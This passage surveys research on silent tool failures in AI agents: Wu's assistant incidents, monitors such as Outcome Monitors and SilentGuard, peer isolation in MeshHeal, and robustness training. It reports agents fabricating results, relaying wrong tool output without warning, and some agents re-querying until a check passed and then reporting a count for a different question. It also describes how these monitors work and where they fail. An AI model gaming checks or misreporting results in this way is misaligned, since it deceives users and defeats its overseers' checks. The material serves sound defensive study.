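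The silent periods lasted from 13 hours to 60 days. According to Wu, bugs in the code itself were found quickly, and the longest silences occurred where no test runs, such as in operating system permissions or in mismatches between the declared settings and what actually runs.

Sixty days is not a reliable maximum. The assistant began running in early March, and the study ended on 2 June, so the study could not have recorded a silent failure much longer than three months. Wu's October follow-up, *Mechanizing the User's Eye*, describes one that lasted about five months. Two jobs called the note-saving program with options it did not recognise. The program discarded the content, saved a note containing only the name of the first option, and reported success. It did this 327 times, and these notes fed into the weekly review and the nightly digest.

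Wu found the problem on 28 September, when an unrelated question led to a count that was zero but should have been positive. The failure must have begun around the end of April, so it was under way during the first study, which omitted it because nobody knew about it.

### Can a system's own checks prevent new failures?

Partway through the first study, Wu and Claude reviewed the first 15 incidents and asked how much the system's rule-based audit, which runs 827 checks every day, had helped.

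| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Could the audit, as it stood before the incident, have caught it? | Fully in 0 of 15, with a partial warning in 2 |
| If not, was it because nobody had thought of checking for that kind of problem? | Yes, in 12 of 15 |
| Do the checks added afterwards block at least half of the same kind of failure? | Yes, in 13 of 15 (87 per cent) |

Wu concludes that audits stop old failures from coming back but do not predict new ones. The 0 per cent result is weak evidence for this, because the sample included only incidents that the automated checks had missed. An audit that had prevented a hundred other failures would still have scored 0 out of 15.

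The 87 per cent is also weaker evidence than it seems, because it is Wu and Claude's judgement about whether the new checks would work. They did not measure how often failures came back. The 12 out of 15 is more informative, because more tests of the existing kinds would not have helped with those incidents.

Some mistakes did recur in the system. Wu added a missing line to one script, and two days later an automated tool introduced the same mistake into eight others. Wu then began to turn such lessons into scans of the whole codebase. None of the mistakes covered by these scans had recurred by June, although some of the scans were only a few weeks old.

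A check can also pass because it does nothing. For months, 67 of the system's checks ran an empty command and reported a pass, because the program that executed them looked for their code in the wrong field. Wu discovered this through sabotage validation, which means deliberately causing the fault a check should catch, confirming that the check raises an alarm, and then undoing the fault. One new check still passed when Wu caused the fault it should have caught. Sabotage validation uses fault injection to test the detector, whereas the earlier experiments used it to test whether a system or an agent copes.

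### An automated reader for the digests

The October follow-up reports an attempt to automate some of the user's reading. Every morning at 06:30, a program checks the assistant's text against five fixed rules, each based on past problems.

| The rule looks for | Background |
|---|---|
| Error codes or status messages in text meant for the user | The Hugging Face "crisis" and the disk-access advice |
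| Weak sources, such as social media posts, presented with phrases like "research shows" | Earlier work on labelling sources by reliability |
| Exact phrases from past fabrications | The invented software release |
| Claims that two things from different fields are "essentially" the same, without a label for the strength of the evidence | Forced analogies that an earlier digest had presented as insight |
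| Repeated filler, or headings with no text beneath them | The weekly review that consisted of leftover headings |

If a rule fires, a language model reads the text and gives a verdict. The model must quote its evidence word for word, and the program searches the text for each quotation and discards any it cannot find. If no quotation survives, the program treats the text as clean.

Wu tested the five rules on 14 texts, without using the language model. They caught all six past fabrications and raised no alarm on four good texts. For each past fabrication, Wu then switched off the rule that had caught it, and every time the text passed as clean. This shows that each rule catches something the others miss, but Wu wrote the rules from those incidents, so they should be expected to catch them again. Four good texts are also too few to show that false alarms are rare, since a program that wrongly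 flagged half of all good texts would still have a 1 in 16 chance of flagging none of the four.

The rules caught none of the remaining four texts, which contained kinds of fabrication that Wu had written no rule for, such as a false report that a conference had accepted a paper. One of the four paraphrased an error without including a code or status message, so the first rule would also have missed "HTTP Error 400" if a model had paraphrased it more thoroughly.

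The language model might have recognised these fabrications, but it reads a text only after a fixed rule is triggered or when the operator forces it to. A new kind of fabrication that triggers no rule therefore does not normally reach the part of the program most likely to catch it. The design saves money because it makes no model calls on days without alarms.

### What happened when it went live

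Wu pre-registered the live trial, writing down the rules for judging the data before looking at them. The program first ran in a mode where its verdicts had no consequences. On its first run it wrongly flagged a star-rating field that appeared in about ten sources, and Wu corrected the rule the same day. It then raised no alarms for 26 days, which met the criteria for putting it into full use. From 26 July its verdicts could lower the assistant's quality scores and alert the operator.

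The registered live period yielded 12 usable days and no verdicts. Precision, the share of alarms that are correct, is therefore undefined, and Wu reports it that way instead of claiming a perfect record. According to the abstract, Wu fixed the analysis rules before the period began, but the main text gives the date as 31 July, five days after the first live day. The discrepancy hardly matters here because there were no verdicts to interpret.

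The program ran on 56 further days up to 5 October, again without a verdict. On 18 August Wu noticed that a digest had invented a reliability label for a source and rated a social media post too highly. Wu also noticed twice in this period that the nightly digest drew nearly all of its citations from a single month. The first repair had passed all 22 of its tests but only moved the problem from one end of the archive to the other. No existing rule covered either fault, and Wu wrote an automatic check for each only after noticing it.

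Even a perfect reader of digests could judge at most eight of Wu's 24 labelled incidents, because the other 16 left no text. Only three of those eight were fully visible to the program.

The program also produced ten silent failures by the end of the registered period. It once read only the first 2,000 characters of an intact text and reported that the text had been cut off. For about two months, its tests wrote invented results into the record that Wu later needed to judge it. The switch for putting it into full use was not connected to anything, which Wu discovered by checking before relying on it. On the first live day, its verdicts arrived too late to affect the quality scores, although the reports stated that they had. Normal operation fully exposed none of the ten, and Wu found them by reading the program's reports sceptically, reviewing the code and checking the evidence.

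From August to the end of September, Wu also reviewed the system's other checks by asking what each would report if the thing it checked had already failed. One reported that an audit log was in order even if somebody had deleted the whole log. A scan for leaked passwords and keys reported "no leaks" both when it found none and when it could not run.

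## Who should check tool results, and who should act on the check?

Wu's assistant kept passing thousands of tests while its user received false reports or nothing at all. Cloud engineers had seen the same gap between internal checks and clients' experience, and one of their remedies was to send probes that imitate clients. In Microsoft's Pingmesh, the servers in a data centre regularly send one another small test messages and measure how long the replies take. *Live Forensics for Distributed Storage Systems* (2019) describes a similar method for storage, in which probes called Store-Pings create, read, write and delete files as a client would. Engineers place the probes at different points in the system and compare the results to find the component that causes a slowdown.

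Such probes still miss faults that affect only requests they don't resemble.

### How Panorama used the clients' own errors

*Capturing and Enhancing In Situ System Observability for Failure Detection* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2018) describes Panorama, which instead detects failures from the real requests that the components of a large system constantly send one another. When a request fails, the component that sent it usually writes the error in its own log and tries again, but does not report it to the separate program that detects failures. Panorama makes the component report the error as well.

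The developers of one component have little reason to write code that reports on another, so Panorama adds the reports automatically:

1. A tool analyses a program's source code and finds the places where one component calls another and handles a failed call.
2. At each place, it inserts an instruction that reports the outcome of the call.
3. Panorama collects the reports from different callers and reaches a verdict on the component that they called.

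According to a reader's notes on the paper, *osdi18 Capturing and Enhancing In Situ System Observability for Failure Detection*, Panorama groups reports by context, such as the kind of operation. It judges a component unhealthy in a context if the latest report there is bad, or if good reports do not form a strict majority. This grouping would help with a fault like the one in ZooKeeper, where clients could read data but their writes timed out. If all the reports were counted together, many successful reads could outweigh the failed writes.

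Communication through an intermediary is harder to judge. If a program successfully puts a request in a queue, that is no evidence that the component behind the queue works. Panorama includes techniques for such cases.

Huang and colleagues reproduced 15 real gray failures. Panorama detected all of them in less than 7 seconds, while existing detectors caught only one within 300 seconds. These failures had already been diagnosed, so the result does not show what share of new ones Panorama would catch.

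Azure also pooled its clients' evidence in the system that traced virtual-disk failures to overloaded storage and rebooting switches. *Deepview*, the paper on that system, reports that unexplained disk failures fell from tens of thousands to several hundred and that engineers could detect incidents in under 10 minutes.

Both systems depend on a client noticing something wrong, such as an error or a timeout. An agent that received last month's timetable would report a successful call, so something has to check the content of what agents receive before they can serve as observers.

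### Rules learned from fault-free runs

Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026), in *Outcome Monitors*, leave the check to the harness and the response to the agent. Their program first records what each tool returns in runs without faults and keeps the patterns that held every time. It looks for several kinds:

- A field is always present and always has the same data type.
- A value repeats something from the request, such as a flight number.
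- A number is always positive.
- A field contains only a few different values, such as the possible statuses of an order.
- Two numbers always have the same linear relation, as a price and its converted amount would.
- One date never falls after another.

Each pattern needs a minimum number of examples, such as three for a positive number and four for a linear relation. The program extracted about 15,000 rules from 400 runs in less than two seconds, without calling a language model. The researchers never tested a task with rules learned from that same task.

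When a result breaks a rule, the harness passes it on unchanged, with a note that names the broken rule and lists other tools the agent could use. The agent may ignore the note.

Panthi and Abdelfattah tested the notes on 80 of the harder tasks in ToolMaze, the benchmark whose silent faults common sense can detect. Four models completed 35 of 320 runs (10.9 per cent) without the notes and 90 (28.1 per cent) with them, so most runs still failed. Each of the four improved by between 12.5 and 25 percentage points. A fifth model, tested separately, completed 5 of the 80 tasks without the notes and 20 with them.

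The researchers then varied the note to find out which part helped. In this test, the harness attached a general caution to every result, suspect or not.

| What the agent received | Completed runs (of 114) |
|---|---|
| The result alone | 29 |
| The result and a caution | 30 |
| The result, a caution and a list of alternative tools | 43 |

The caution alone had almost no effect. The agents could already call every tool on the list, but the tool descriptions did not show which tools could replace others. ToolMaze supplies that information. In a live system, a developer would have to write it, and some tools have no substitute.

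One of the method's two main limits is that it detects only faults that break a learned pattern. It flagged about 80 per cent of ToolMaze's silent faults in the harder tasks. When the researchers injected faults modelled on the incidents in Wu's assistant, it flagged about 46 per cent, and the notes did not raise the completion rate. With one of the two models tested, it caught 25 of 30 faults in structured values but only 6 of 27 in plausible text.

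The second is false alarms. In 114 pairs of fault-free runs, agents completed 74 tasks with the notes and 74 without them, but five tasks succeeded only with the notes and five only without. Panthi and Abdelfattah calculated that, on the most pessimistic reading of their results, the notes would help overall only if at least 32 per cent of tasks encountered a fault. On their central estimates, the notes would never do net harm.

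### A second model that checks the final answer

Kaynar and colleagues gave the task of checking to a monitor that combines code with a second, stronger language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Once an error has appeared in a run, the second model reviews each step and may send the agent advice, for example to stop repeating a call that cannot succeed. When the agent submits its answer, the monitor applies up to four checks:

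1. Code extracts the main values from the answer and searches the tool results for them. If none of them appears there, the monitor rejects the answer.
2. If the answer contains no value that code can check, the monitor asks the agent to restate it.
3. If the task asks for a total, an average or a count, code recalculates it from the rows the agent retrieved and rejects a mismatch. This happens before the first check can reject anything, because a correct total may not appear in any tool result.
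4. The second model reads the remaining answers, but judges only whether the agent answered a different question from the one it was asked.

After a rejection, the agent may revise its answer once. In an earlier version, the researchers only asked a model whether each answer was fabricated. Of that version's 118 rejections, 46 were of wrong answers and 39 were of correct ones.

With the full monitor, the share of correct answers in runs with faults rose from 45.6 to 56.3 per cent, and fabrication fell from 17.3 to 10.8 per cent. Without the fourth check, 54.7 per cent of answers were correct and fabrication was 13.4 per cent. The researchers did not test the step-by-step advice alone, so the results do not show how much of the gain came from checking the answers. The two Llama models improved most. Claude Haiku 4.5 fabricated less often, but its share of correct answers fell by 5.7 percentage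 points.

The monitor was weakest on partial data, which had caused the most fabrication. It cut fabrication there only from 38.3 to 32.1 per cent, and not at all without the fourth check. A shortened table contains no error message, so the monitor never intervened in 224 of 324 such runs. The final checks cannot expose the problem either. When the agent added up half the rows and reported $32,000, the code would get the same total from the same rows.

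The first check rejects an answer only if none of the main values appears in the tool results, so an answer that combines a real value with an invented one could pass.

This supervision requires many extra model calls. The second model averaged 6.4 review calls per run, while the agent took 11 steps.

### The count identity

Both monitors look for evidence in results that the agent or tool has already produced. Dip and colleagues, whose survey found silent faults in 11 of 15 research APIs, instead get new evidence by sending the service more queries. Their system, SilentGuard, tests invariants, which are properties that every correct result must satisfy.

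For counts, the invariant is simple. If *A* and *B* are two conditions, every record that meets *A* either meets *B* or does not. Writing *N* for the count that the service returns:

*N*(*A* and *B*) + *N*(*A* and not *B*) = *N*(*A*)

In the laboratory catalogue described earlier, 240 samples passed quality control and 60 of those were tumours. The agent's filter for tumours had the wrong name, so the service ignored it. Suppose the harness now sends the two extra queries.

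| Query | Correct service | Service that ignores the tumour filter |
|---|---|---|
| Passed, tumour | 60 | 240 |
| Passed, not tumour | 180 | 240 |
| Sum of the two | 240 | 480 |
| Passed | 240 | 240 |

The correct service satisfies the identity, but the faulty one does not, because 480 does not equal 240. The harness can flag 240 as unreliable without having the right answer.

The identity also exposes other faults. If the service adds 1 to every count, the two parts sum to 61 + 181 = 242, but the whole is reported as 241. If it caps every count at 5, the parts sum to 10, but the whole is reported as 5.

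The harness has to run this test for each condition in the query, which takes 2*k* extra queries for *k* conditions. If it tested only the quality filter in the example, it would miss the fault. The service would ignore the tumour filter, so a query for tumours that did not pass would return 160, and a query for all tumours would return the whole catalogue of 400. The identity would still hold, since 240 + 160 = 400.

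SilentGuard uses other checks for other kinds of request. If a service publishes a list of its parameters, the harness rejects any request with an unlisted parameter. If the agent asks for records instead of a count, the harness checks that each record meets the filter. Where no exact invariant exists, the harness uses learned rules like those of Panthi and Abdelfattah.

### Warning the agent or withholding the value

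Dip and colleagues tested what should happen after a check fails. They had seven open-weight models each count records in a catalogue, which held 400 invented entries and returned only totals. They injected six types of silent fault, and each fault recurred on every call, so asking again gave the same wrong number.

| What the harness did | Wrong | Correct | No answer | Correct with no fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
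| Nothing | 74.0% | 16.4% | 9.6% | 84.9% |
| Warned the agent that the result had failed the check | 70.1% | 14.1% | 15.9% | 86.3% |
| Warned, and allowed the agent to abstain | 18.2% | 5.0% | 76.8% | 83.5% |
| Withheld the value (SilentGuard) | 1.7% | 2.4% | 95.8% | 84.9% |

The warning alone barely helped, although the agents noticed it. In a test with an earlier version of the check, their stated confidence fell from 1.00 in fault-free runs to 0.43 after a warning. In 40 per cent of the wrong answers, they mentioned the warning but still gave the number.

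Wrong answers fell steeply when the prompt also allowed the answer "cannot be determined". But the share of wrong answers still ranged from 0 to 59 per cent across the seven models, so a developer could not rely on this instruction. Allowing that answer without the check's evidence had almost no effect, and 73.3 per cent of answers were wrong.

When SilentGuard finds that a result breaks an exact invariant, it repeats the request once. If the check fails again, the harness removes the count from the result. It then accepts only a count that has passed the check, and after two rejections it answers for the agent that the count cannot be determined. The 1.7 per cent therefore mainly measures how well the check detects these faults, and does not mean that agents with SilentGuard found more right answers.

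A separate experiment compared evidence with enforcement. A language model judged each tool result as trustworthy or suspect. The table gives the share of wrong answers under faults.

| | Verdict passed to the agent as advice | Harness blocks suspect results |
|---|---|---|
| Judge reads only the task, request and result | 71.7% | 70.8% |
| Judge also reads the extra queries | 71.2% | 6.1% |

Blocking did little when the judge had no evidence, because a wrong count looks like a right one. Giving the judge evidence also did little when the agent could ignore the verdict. The agent still reported the suspect count in 77.4 per cent of the runs that the better-informed judge flagged.

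Hiding counts that fail the check also matters. In one variant, the harness accepted only counts that passed the check but left the failed count visible, and 8.8 per cent of answers were wrong. Some agents kept sending new queries until one passed, then reported that query's count even though the query answered a different question.

Newer models did not solve the problem by themselves. Without help, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reported a wrong count in 89.4 per cent of faulty runs, more than the average open model. Warnings cut its rate to 11.3 per cent, or 2.3 per cent with permission to abstain. Two other versions, Terra and Luna, were still wrong in 35.9 and 45.1 per cent of faulty runs when given both warnings and permission to abstain. With SilentGuard, none of the three exceeded 1.4 per cent.

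The researchers also told these three models to run the identity check themselves. Wrong answers fell to 4.5 per cent, but correct answers on fault-free tasks fell from 92.1 to 20.4 per cent, apparently because the models refused to answer most tasks. The check's effect therefore depended heavily on whether the harness or the model ran it.

### Why do two tests of Outcome Monitors disagree?

Panthi and Abdelfattah reported that their notes more than doubled the number of completed tasks. In Dip and colleagues' test, 72.2 per cent of answers were wrong with the same method, compared with 74.0 per cent with no guard.

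The type of fault explains most of the difference. A count of 240 is a positive whole number in the usual field, so it breaks no pattern learned from correct results. The learned rules flagged a wrong count in only 3.5 per cent of faulty runs and raised false alarms in 6.2 per cent of fault-free runs. Letting the harness block flagged results hardly changed the outcome, because the rules flagged so few. ToolMaze's faults, such as a negative price, are much more likely to break a pattern.

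Dip and colleagues also ran both methods on ToolMaze, where the results were much closer to the original ones. With silent faults, agents completed 30.5 per cent of tasks with Outcome Monitors and 23.2 per cent with a written checklist in the prompt. This comparison included no agents using neither method, so it neither confirms nor contradicts the exact size of the original gain.

The two papers also seem to disagree about whether a warning helps once a check has found a fault. That depends partly on what alternatives the agent has. Many ToolMaze tasks offer another tool for the same step, and the list of alternatives was the part of the note that worked. In the catalogue test, the fault affected every query to the service, so an agent often had no way to get the right count and needed to abstain. Panthi and Abdelfattah's agents also had ToolMaze's warning in their prompt, which gave them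 permission to stop, similar to the permission that made warnings effective in the catalogue test.

One result from the catalogue supports Panthi and Abdelfattah's finding. When the warning also named tools the agent could use to redo the step, wrong answers fell from 70.1 to 37.2 per cent. But correct answers did not rise, and most of the drop in wrong answers came from agents giving no answer.

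### What withholding costs

The main drawback is lost answers. Dip and colleagues estimated the effect if a quarter of all tasks had a fault, which gives roughly these figures for 100 tasks.

| | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guard | 68 | 22 | 10 |
| SilentGuard | 64 | 2 | 34 |

SilentGuard prevents 20 wrong answers and loses 4 correct ones. Most of the lost answers probably come from one type of fault, in which the service ignored the word "not". The agent's own query rarely used that word, so its count was often right. But the check's extra queries depended on it, so the check failed and the harness withheld a correct count.

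SilentGuard's drawback shrinks when faults are rarer, because it answered as many fault-free tasks correctly as an unguarded agent did. The invariant held on all 25 live queries tried and on 49 correct answers checked later, but with so few checks, its false-alarm rate could still be a few per cent.

Incomplete data can cause false alarms. Suppose the catalogue doesn't record the type of 10 of the 240 samples that passed, and the service counts them neither as tumours nor as non-tumours. The two counts, 60 and 170, then add up to 230 instead of 240, so the harness withholds the correct count of 60. The counts can also fail to add up if records change between queries.

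The extra queries also take time. On faulty runs, SilentGuard took 18.9 seconds on average, compared with 9.2 without a guard, and used almost three times as many tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes). The judge model took 47.2 seconds. Checking conditions in random order and stopping at the first failure would detect as many faults with 2.3 extra queries per faulty result instead of 5.2. A correct result would still need all the queries, even if the service answering them is already overloaded.

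#### Faults that keep the identity true

Some wrong counts pass the check. Suppose the catalogue contains 20 samples labelled "tumour-adjacent" that passed quality control, and the service matches any label that begins with "tumour". It returns 80 tumours and 160 non-tumours. These add up to 240, so the identity holds, but the correct tumour count is 60.

A service whose wrong answers are consistent with each other passes any check that relies only on those answers. When Dip and colleagues deliberately built a service like this, such a check caught at most 2.8 per cent of its wrong counts. A stale copy of a database could also pass, because its totals may still add up for last month, and only an independent source could show that it was out of date.

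After finalising the method, the researchers also wrote six new types of fault and ran the harness on them without a model. Wrong counts fell from 61.1 to 24.5 per cent, a much smaller drop than for the original six, and correct counts fell from 38.9 to 19.0 per cent. All the remaining wrong counts passed the check.

An alternative to SilentGuard recalculates a failed count by another route instead of withholding it. On the new faults it returned more correct counts than SilentGuard (79 against 41 of 216), but also more wrong ones (102 against 53). It marked 49 of its wrong counts as verified, so a user could not have told them from the correct ones.

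#### When the agent can correct its request

When a filter is misnamed, an agent can sometimes do better than withhold its answer. Dip and colleagues tested agents on nine real APIs, using documentation with one filter name slightly wrong. Without a guard, 89.8 per cent of answers were wrong, while with SilentGuard 21.3 per cent were wrong and 69.5 per cent were correct.

The check against published parameters accounted for this gain, and did just as well alone. It stopped the request before the service could silently ignore the filter, and returned an error listing the valid parameters, so the agent could correct the name and get the right answer.

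The check worked less well when the filter belongs inside a search text, as in the NCBI gene database, because a list of parameters does not describe what the text may contain. It also could not detect a badly formatted value in a valid parameter. When it was the only check, agents that used the wrong date format on the wildlife service iNaturalist gave only wrong answers. SilentGuard also changes a filter's value to see whether the count changes. Adding this test cut wrong answers to 20.0 per cent, though only 2.9 per cent were correct.

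#### When simply asking again works better

Dip and colleagues found that blind retry, a cruder method than SilentGuard, worked better for faults that go away after a call or two. Blind retry sends every call twice and gives the agent the second result. On ToolMaze tasks with a silent fault in the first call, agents completed 60.4 per cent with blind retry and 47.6 per cent with SilentGuard. Exact invariants aren't possible in ToolMaze, so SilentGuard repeated a call only when a learned rule flagged the result, and it missed faults that broke no rule.

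Blind retries did not fix lasting faults, and left 74.4 per cent of the catalogue answers and 89.5 per cent of the real-API answers wrong. They also repeated an average of 2.36 actions, such as bookings, payments and messages, per ToolMaze run, compared with 0.24 for SilentGuard. A harness could avoid much of this harm by repeating only calls that read data.

### Routing around a bad component and letting it back

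These methods judge one result or answer at a time. A harness that uses the same tool for many tasks could also record which tools have failed and avoid them. *Graph-Based Self-Healing Tool Routing for Cost-Efficient LLM Agents* (Bholani, 2026) describes a program that represents tools as nodes in a graph, with a weight on each connection. When a tool fails, the program sets the weights of its connections to infinity and finds the remaining route with the lowest total weight. It calls the language model only if no route is left. In 19 test scenarios, the program matched the results of an agent that reasoned about each step, with 9 model calls instead of 123.

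The program detects failures from timeouts, errors and refused connections, so a wrong timetable returned with a success code would not change the route. Bholani also proposes readmitting a tool by sending it one test request after a waiting period and, if that succeeds, gradually lowering the tool's cost again. The experiments did not test this.

Chen and colleagues tested both exclusion and readmission in MeshHeal, their network of agents that review one another. The system first protects the current task by having a neighbour score each agent's output three times before anyone uses it. If the middle score is low or the scores differ widely, two reviewers discuss the output, and if they also reject it, they write a replacement.

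MeshHeal then uses the same scores to compare each agent with neighbours that did the same type of task, averaging its last eight shortfalls against them. An agent that falls moderately behind becomes "watched", and two reviewers check everything it produces. One that falls far behind twice in a row becomes "isolated" and gets no ordinary work.

With one pair of models, a fixed score limit wrongly isolated all four healthy agents, while comparing agents with their peers isolated none of them and still caught both degraded ones.

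An isolated agent produces no new evidence, so MeshHeal tests it. The agent becomes eligible after every ten tasks. It then gets the next suitable task, and two other agents review its work. If its scores recover, it returns first to "watched" status and later to normal.

Chen and colleagues replaced the strong model behind two of six agents with a weak one, at different times, and later restored the strong one. Over five runs, MeshHeal isolated the two agents after an average of 8 and 12 tasks. Neither returned to ordinary work before its model was restored. They then needed about 45 tasks to regain normal status, probably because a test every ten tasks replaces the old low scores slowly. This caution reduces capacity somewhat, but it avoids the loop in which Azure's storage manager kept readmitting a full server.

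Across three sets of reasoning and knowledge questions, MeshHeal answered 83.9 per cent correctly while two agents were degraded. The best competing method answered 80.7 per cent correctly and used more than twice as many tokens. The tasks suited peer review because a reviewer could often work out the answer independently. Healthy agents received an average score of 0.89 and degraded ones 0.08. If all the agents relied on the same outdated timetable, their reviews would agree, and comparing them would not reveal the error.

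## Can agents be trained to handle silent and slow faults?

The checks in the previous section leave the model unchanged, but developers can also train the model itself. In supervised training, a model learns to imitate written examples of good behaviour. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks many times and becomes more likely to repeat the behaviour that earned the highest rewards. Researchers have tried both methods with tools deliberately made to fail. Both help agents recover from failures that produce an error message, but there is little evidence on silent faults.

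### Imitating written recoveries

*PALADIN* (Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues, 2025) used supervised training to teach agents to recover from errors. The researchers cut off each recorded run of an agent using tools at its first error and had GPT-5 write a continuation in which the agent recovered, for example by retrying, switching tools or explaining why it had to stop. The training set contained more than 50,000 runs, about 80 per cent of them with a failure. When the trained agent meets an error in use, a program also finds the most similar case in a bank of about 55 example failures and gives the agent the recommended response.

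On the researchers' own test, the open-weight model Gemma 3 12B recovered from 23.8 per cent of failures before training and 89.7 per cent with the full method. It recovered from 61.4 per cent without the example bank, so much of the gain came from the help the bank gives at run time. GPT-5 wrote the recoveries, simulated the tools and graded the results, so the test may partly measure how closely an agent's recoveries match GPT-5's.

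Vuddanti and colleagues list silent failures and partial results among the faults they injected. But their worked examples are visible errors such as timeouts, refused logins and garbled replies, and they report no separate result for silent faults. The example bank cannot help with them, because the search for a similar case starts from an error.

### Deciding in advance whether a task can still be done

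Random faults make recovery hard to grade. An agent that blindly retries looks skilful if the fault happens to disappear, and a sensible agent may look incompetent if it happens to persist. In *Bench2Robust*, Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), most of them at Amazon, therefore set the fault conditions before each training attempt. The agent handles customer-service requests for a simulated shop, such as exchanging an item, using tools that look up and change orders.

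| Situation | What the tools do | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| Retry works | No tool fails permanently | Try again |
| Switch needed | One of several equivalent tools fails every time | Use another |
| Nothing works | Every route to finishing the task fails every time | Stop and pass the case to a person |

Any call to a tool that isn't permanently blocked also has a 40 per cent chance of a random fault. Of those 40 percentage points, 26 come from six explicit faults: a timeout, a rate limit, a server error, a refused login, a garbled reply and an error about changed field names. In these cases the tool doesn't carry out the request. The other 14 points come from three silent faults, which empty important fields, return an old value (such as "pending" for an order that has arrived) or shift a number by 10 to 25 per cent. In these cases the tool carries out the request and only the reply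 is wrong. Chen and colleagues describe the 40 per cent rate as a stress test, not an estimate of how often real services fail.

The reward for a completed task is the product of two factors:

- The efficiency factor is 1 for up to 12 turns and falls by 0.02 for each further turn, to no less than 0.3.
- The repetition factor is 1, but drops to 0.5 if the agent makes the same call three times and to 0 if it makes it four times or more.

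An agent that completes a task in 20 turns without repetition therefore earns 0.84. An agent that does not complete the task earns 0.3 times the share of the required actions it performed, multiplied by the repetition factor, so performing half of them earns at most 0.15. Without this partial credit, every attempt at 38 per cent of the training tasks received the same reward, so the algorithm could not learn from them.

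The researchers deliberately gave no reward for stopping when no tool works, because agents might learn to stop too early. As a result, the reward does not directly discourage fabrication. An agent that falsely claims success gets the same reward as one that takes the same actions and honestly reports the problem.

Training begins with easy faults and adds harder situations in five phases.

| Phase | Most random faults per task | Retry / switch / nothing works | Training moves on when |
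|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 100% / 0 / 0 | The average reward exceeds 0.25 three times running |
| 2 | 2 | 80% / 20% / 0 | The agent switches tools in more than 25% of cases and passes more than 25% of tasks |
| 3 | 5 | 60% / 40% / 0 | Same as phase 2 |
| 4 | 5 | 40% / 50% / 10% | The agent hands over more than half of the impossible tasks, uses fewer than 15 turns and does no worse on the others |
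| 5 | 5 | 30% / 45% / 25% | Training ends, early if the agent keeps handing over too many tasks |

### How much did training add?

The main test used a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, a small open-weight model. The researchers trained it on 937 tasks and tested it on 402 others. They also wrote recovery notes for the prompt, called Bayesian Tool Memory. For each tool and type of error, the notes give the share of earlier runs that still succeeded. They also list alternative tools and a few rules, such as retrying once before trying anything else. The model had the notes throughout training and was tested with and without them.

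| Version of the model | No faults | Faults | Faults, with extra equivalent tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 64.3% | 20.1% | 31.9% |
| Trained | 64.5% | 26.4% | 38.8% |
| Untrained, with notes | 65.3% | 36.9% | 43.6% |
| Trained, with notes | 63.9% | 40.8% | 45.5% |

Training alone added 6.3 percentage points on faulted tasks, and the notes alone added 16.8. With the notes already in the prompt, training added only 3.9. That gain is larger than the variation between the five test runs (a standard deviation of 1.2 to 1.6 points), but each model was trained only once, so the variation between training runs is unknown. Performance without faults hardly changed. Even the best version's task completion rate was 23 points lower with faults than without.

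Part of the benefit from the notes may not carry over to live use. After each test task, a program used the benchmark's verdict to update the success rates in the notes. A live system often has no such verdict, especially after a silent fault. Across all 1,339 tasks, including those used in training, fixed notes still raised the untrained model's pass rate from 23.2 to 37.8 per cent, compared with 41.6 per cent for updated notes.

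The trained skill transferred weakly to other tasks. Without notes, training on shop tasks raised the pass rate under faults from 30.7 to 33.4 per cent on airline tasks, from 13.5 to 15.0 per cent on a general test of tool use, and from 19.3 to 20.2 per cent on telecoms support. The last two gains amount to three tasks out of 200 and one out of 114, which could easily be chance.

### The silent faults separately

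Chen and colleagues also broke down the pass rates by fault. This breakdown covers training only in combination with the notes.

| Fault | Untrained | Untrained, with notes | Trained, with notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout | 12.4% | 32.5% | 38.1% |
| Rate limit | 15.2% | 33.1% | 40.5% |
| Server error | 6.2% | 31.2% | 34.8% |
| Garbled reply | 11.5% | 36.8% | 37.8% |
| Refused login | 13.5% | 25.9% | 36.1% |
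| Changed field names | 14.9% | 27.5% | 40.0% |
| Silent: emptied fields | 20.6% | 29.1% | 33.6% |
| Silent: old value | 28.9% | 31.6% | 37.0% |
| Silent: wrong value | 33.8% | 29.2% | 39.8% |

The notes raised the pass rate by 12 to 25 points for explicit faults. For silent faults, they raised it by 8.5 points for emptied fields and 2.7 for old values, and lowered it by 4.6 for wrong values. The difference makes sense, because a note about what to do after a timeout helps only an agent that knows a timeout has happened. Training on top of the notes added 4.5 to 10.5 points on silent faults, about as much as on explicit ones.

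The pass rate can't show whether training taught the model to detect wrong data. The untrained model did better with silent faults than with explicit ones, although earlier experiments found silent faults much harder to notice. The likely reason is that an agent can often exchange the right item despite a wrong price in a reply, whereas a tool that returned an error has done nothing. An agent could pass without noticing the wrong price, and could repeat it to the customer. If runs contained several types of fault, as in the main test, the rows for different fault types also overlap.

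A more direct test of silent faults is less encouraging. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, planted wrong results in a web search, in summaries written by another model and in a program that runs code, then counted how often 14 models repeated them in their final answers. Search results containing a value that was once correct, or easily confused with the right one, misled the models 68.0 per cent of the time, against 12.6 per cent for an unrelated value such as "11" for the name of the German chancellor. The models adopted wrong results more often for facts that change quickly, so outdated data is an especially difficult silent fault.

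Several kinds of further training had only limited success in reducing how often models adopted wrong tool results. Instructing models to verify results worked better and largely preserved accuracy when the tools were right. In some runs, the model questioned the result in its written reasoning and even included the correct answer, but still gave the user the wrong one without a warning. Training that only improved detection would not fix those cases.

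### Training in a noisy environment

In *Learning to Act under Noise*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained agents with NoisyAgent, a method that disturbs both the simulated user and the tools. The simulated users were vague or changed their minds. The tools returned errors, truncated results, misleading information or irrelevant detail, so the training data included silent faults. A language model generated the disturbances.

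The agent made many attempts at each task, at most half of them with noise. The algorithm compared noisy attempts only with other noisy ones. When the success rates with and without noise were within 5 percentage points, the program made the noise harsher and more frequent. The table gives average scores for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on two kinds of customer-service task.

| | Shop, noisy | Shop, clean | Food delivery, noisy | Food delivery, clean |
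|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 24.1 | 35.3 | 11.8 | 13.8 |
| Trained without noise (GSPO, the method NoisyAgent builds on) | 31.8 | 46.5 | 16.0 | 21.3 |
| Trained with noise | 36.4 | 47.6 | 21.5 | 22.3 |

Training with noise in some attempts beat ordinary training by about 5 points in noisy conditions and did no harm in clean ones. When every attempt had noise, the score on noisy delivery tasks was only 13.3, barely above the untrained model's.

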